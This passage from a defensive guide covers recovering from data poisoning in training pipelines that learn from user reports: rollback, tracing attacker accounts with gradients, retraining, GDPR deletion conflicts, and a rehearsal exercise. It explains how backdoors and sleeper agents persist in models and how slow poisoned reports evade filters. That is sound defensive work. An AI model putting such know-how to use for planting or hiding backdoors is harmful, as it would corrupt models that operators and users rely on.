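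One solution is to run the golden dataset and a short comparison before every release, and to run the slower checks, including the scanner, long agent tasks and human review, on one version a day. Users might then have a bad model for a day before anyone finds the fault, so the operator could give sensitive customers only versions that have passed the slower checks.

Frequent retraining can also limit how long a bad model stays in use, but only if the fault doesn't pass to the next version. If a detector rebuilds its table of counts from each day's reports, false counts disappear a day after the attacker stops. A coding model that starts each cycle from its previous weights may keep the fault. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor weaken slowly under clean training. Syros and colleagues saw almost no change after 12 to 22 steps, though runs that short don't rule out slow fading. An operator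 therefore can't count on the next few releases to remove a backdoor.

### Stopping and going back

When staff suspect poisoning, they should first stop training and automatic releases, or the pipeline will keep building new models on the bad one. Bursztein advises having controls to delay or halt processing and knowing in advance whom to call. The operator can keep collecting reports in a separate store, where they may help identify the attacker.

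The next step is to return to an earlier model. If staff know an input that reveals the fault, they can find the last good version by testing the middle one, discarding the half that can't contain the change, and repeating. For 144 versions from the past 30 days, this takes about eight rounds, provided that the fault persisted once it appeared. If they don't know such an input, they have to choose a version that predates the first suspicious report by some margin.

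The operator should also roll back its filters and thresholds, because they may be based on the same false reports. An older malware detector won't have been trained on last week's malware, so the operator needs temporary rules to detect it. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, and an operator that can't wait that long has to keep an earlier version ready to run.

Saved models also need protection. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that someone can create a sleeper agent, an agent with a hidden backdoor, by editing fewer than ten neurons, although frontier AI agents can detect such edits. An operator who signs each model file when saving it can check the signature to detect later tampering, but not earlier poisoning.

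### Tracing the responsible senders

Tracing a fault to the training data starts with an example of the fault, such as an insecure suggestion. Staff can search the data for similar text, but a report can contribute to a fault without resembling the example. A more general method compares how training on each report would change the model's weights with how training on the bad output would change them.

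The push is a list of numbers called a gradient, one for each weight. Suppose a model has two weights, and training it to produce the bad output would push them by (3, 4). To compare a report with this, multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

| Report | Its push on the weights | Comparison with the bad output |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 3) | 3 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 18 |
| B | (4, −3) | 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0 |
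| C | (−2, −1) | 3 × (−2) + 4 × (−1) = −10 |

Report A made the bad output more likely, B had no effect on it, and C made it less likely. In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues at Google proposed summing such comparisons over several saved versions of a model, because a report's effect changes during training. The method is too slow for billions of tokens, so the operator would first narrow the search by date and subject.

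Scores for single reports are noisy, and an honest user of the same library may score as highly as an attacker. Totals are more reliable when scores are added up by sender, and then by features that senders share. For example, 60 accounts opened on the same day are suspicious if they have high scores. To check, staff can train one copy of the model without those accounts' reports and another without the same number of randomly chosen reports on the same subject. If the fault disappears only from the first copy, the accounts probably caused it.

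*Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) describes a method that starts from one known error, groups training examples by their effect on the model, and repeatedly discards groups that did not contribute to the error. The method worked well on image and malware classifiers. It is harder to apply to telemetry because the reports that caused the error may be spread over hundreds of model versions.

### Removing the data and retraining

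After tracing the senders, the operator should remove everything they sent, including reports that look harmless, because partial removal may achieve little. If an attacker had planted 500 documents in the training data of one of Souly and colleagues' models and the operator had removed only half, the remaining 250 could still have created a backdoor.

Some of the contaminated reports will also come from honest people. If the bad model suggested insecure code and thousands of users accepted it, the next model will learn the fault from their acceptances. The operator should keep all reactions to the faulty versions out of the training data, whoever sent them.

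Retraining is expensive, so researchers have looked for machine unlearning methods that make a trained model forget particular examples. A common method trains the model to do badly on those examples while keeping its performance on the rest. But poisoned examples are meant to change how the model handles other inputs. For example, an attacker might add a pattern to harmless training files so that a detector learns to trust malware containing the same pattern. Making the detector forget those files may change its verdicts on them without changing its verdicts on the malware. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several practical methods on image classifiers and language models, and none reliably removed the effects of poisoning, even with a large computing budget.

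Editing the weights directly can fail in the same way. When Khilar restored all the weights in which the method had found signs of a trigger, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, because the model didn't depend on those weights for the backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes removing unknown backdoors through internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. Retraining from a clean version is safer until such a method has withstood attackers who know about it.

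The operator can reduce the computation needed for retraining by dividing the data among separate models, as Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021. With the 101 voting models, for example, removing three senders' data means retraining at most three models.

A system that learns from reactions to its current version can't repeat the last month of training with the bad reports removed, because the remaining reactions were to models that the operator has withdrawn. The operator would have to resume from the clean version and collect new reactions, losing most of the month's improvements.

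The new model then goes through all the release checks and new tests based on the attack. These tests should include partial and altered versions of the trigger, since backdoors often respond to those too.

### Records and the duty to delete

Recovery depends on records that the operator made before the attack:

| Record | What it allows staff to do |
|---|---|
| Which reports went into each model version | Find the last version from before the first false report |
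| A stable number for each sender | Remove everything a sender contributed |
| Which version each user was reacting to | Set aside honest reactions to a bad model |
| Saved models, training code and settings | Go back, and repeat the training |
| Which checks each report passed | Find the check that should have stopped it |

Privacy law can require operators to delete reports they would need for recovery. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in many cases require a company to erase their personal data, and companies may not keep that data for longer than they need it. Replacing names with numbers doesn't remove these duties if the company can still link the numbers to people. Suppose an operator deletes reports after 30 days. If false reports arrive on March 1 and someone finds the insecure code on June 30, the reports have been gone for three months. Staff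 can still return to a February model, but can't trace the senders or retrain on the honest reports from March.

As a compromise, the operator can delete the text of each report early and keep a smaller record for longer, with the sender's number, the date, the subject and the models trained on the report. This record may be enough to identify a group of fake accounts, though the operator still needs a legal basis for keeping it. An operator that receives only totals, as with Prio, has to discard every total that a fake client might have affected.

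Rollback can also bring back deleted data, for example if someone asked for erasure in May and the operator restores a model or dataset from April. The operator should keep a list of the ID numbers of deleted reports and use it to remove those reports from any restored dataset before retraining. A restored model is harder to fix because it was trained on the deleted reports.

An attacker could use a deletion request to destroy the evidence after a model has been trained on their false reports. The GDPR allows a company to keep data it needs for legal claims, but staff would have to suspect the sender before they deleted the data.

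### Rehearsing an attack

Operators can test these procedures by sending themselves harmless false reports. Bursztein cites Google's disaster recovery training as an example of rehearsing for failures. The Commodore 64 exercise tested dashboards in a similar way, but a rehearsal for a training pipeline has to follow the reports beyond the dashboards.

For a code editor, the reports could record users accepting suggestions that contain a meaningless comment, such as "rehearsal-7k2". The name of an invented software library would be a bad choice, because an attacker could publish a real library under that name. The plan has six steps:

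1. Choose two or three organisers who can stop the exercise at any time. They keep a secret list of every marked report.
2. Send reports through ordinary clients and new accounts, some in a burst and others at a slow, steady rate.
3. Count how many survive each stage of the pipeline. Just before training, use the secret list to divert them, so that they never reach the production model.
4. Train two private copies of the model, one with the marked reports and one without, and check whether the comment appears more often in the first copy's suggestions.
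5. Record when an alarm goes off and when a person understands the cause. If nobody has noticed by a set date, tell staff that an attack took place, but not how.
6. Have staff trace the senders and practise the rollback without seeing the list, then compare their findings with it.

A rehearsal might produce results like these, which are invented:

| Measure | Burst | Slow reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 5,000 in one hour | 600 over 30 days |
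| Accepted by the endpoint | 5,000 | 600 |
| Past the sender limits and filters | 400 | 590 |
| Selected for training | 380 | 560 |
| Time until someone noticed | 40 minutes | Not noticed |
| Fake senders traced afterwards | 48 of 50 | 9 of 20 |

In this example, the slow reports put more false data into training than the burst did, even though the attacker sent far fewer of them. The operator should work on detecting groups of related accounts before it spends more on alarms for sudden spikes. If the comment had also appeared in the private copy's suggestions, the 560 reports would have been enough to change the model.

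Afterwards, the organisers delete the marked reports through the company's normal deletion process, then search every database, error store and backup for the comment. If a copy remains anywhere, real deletion requests and the cleanup after a real attack would miss that place too.
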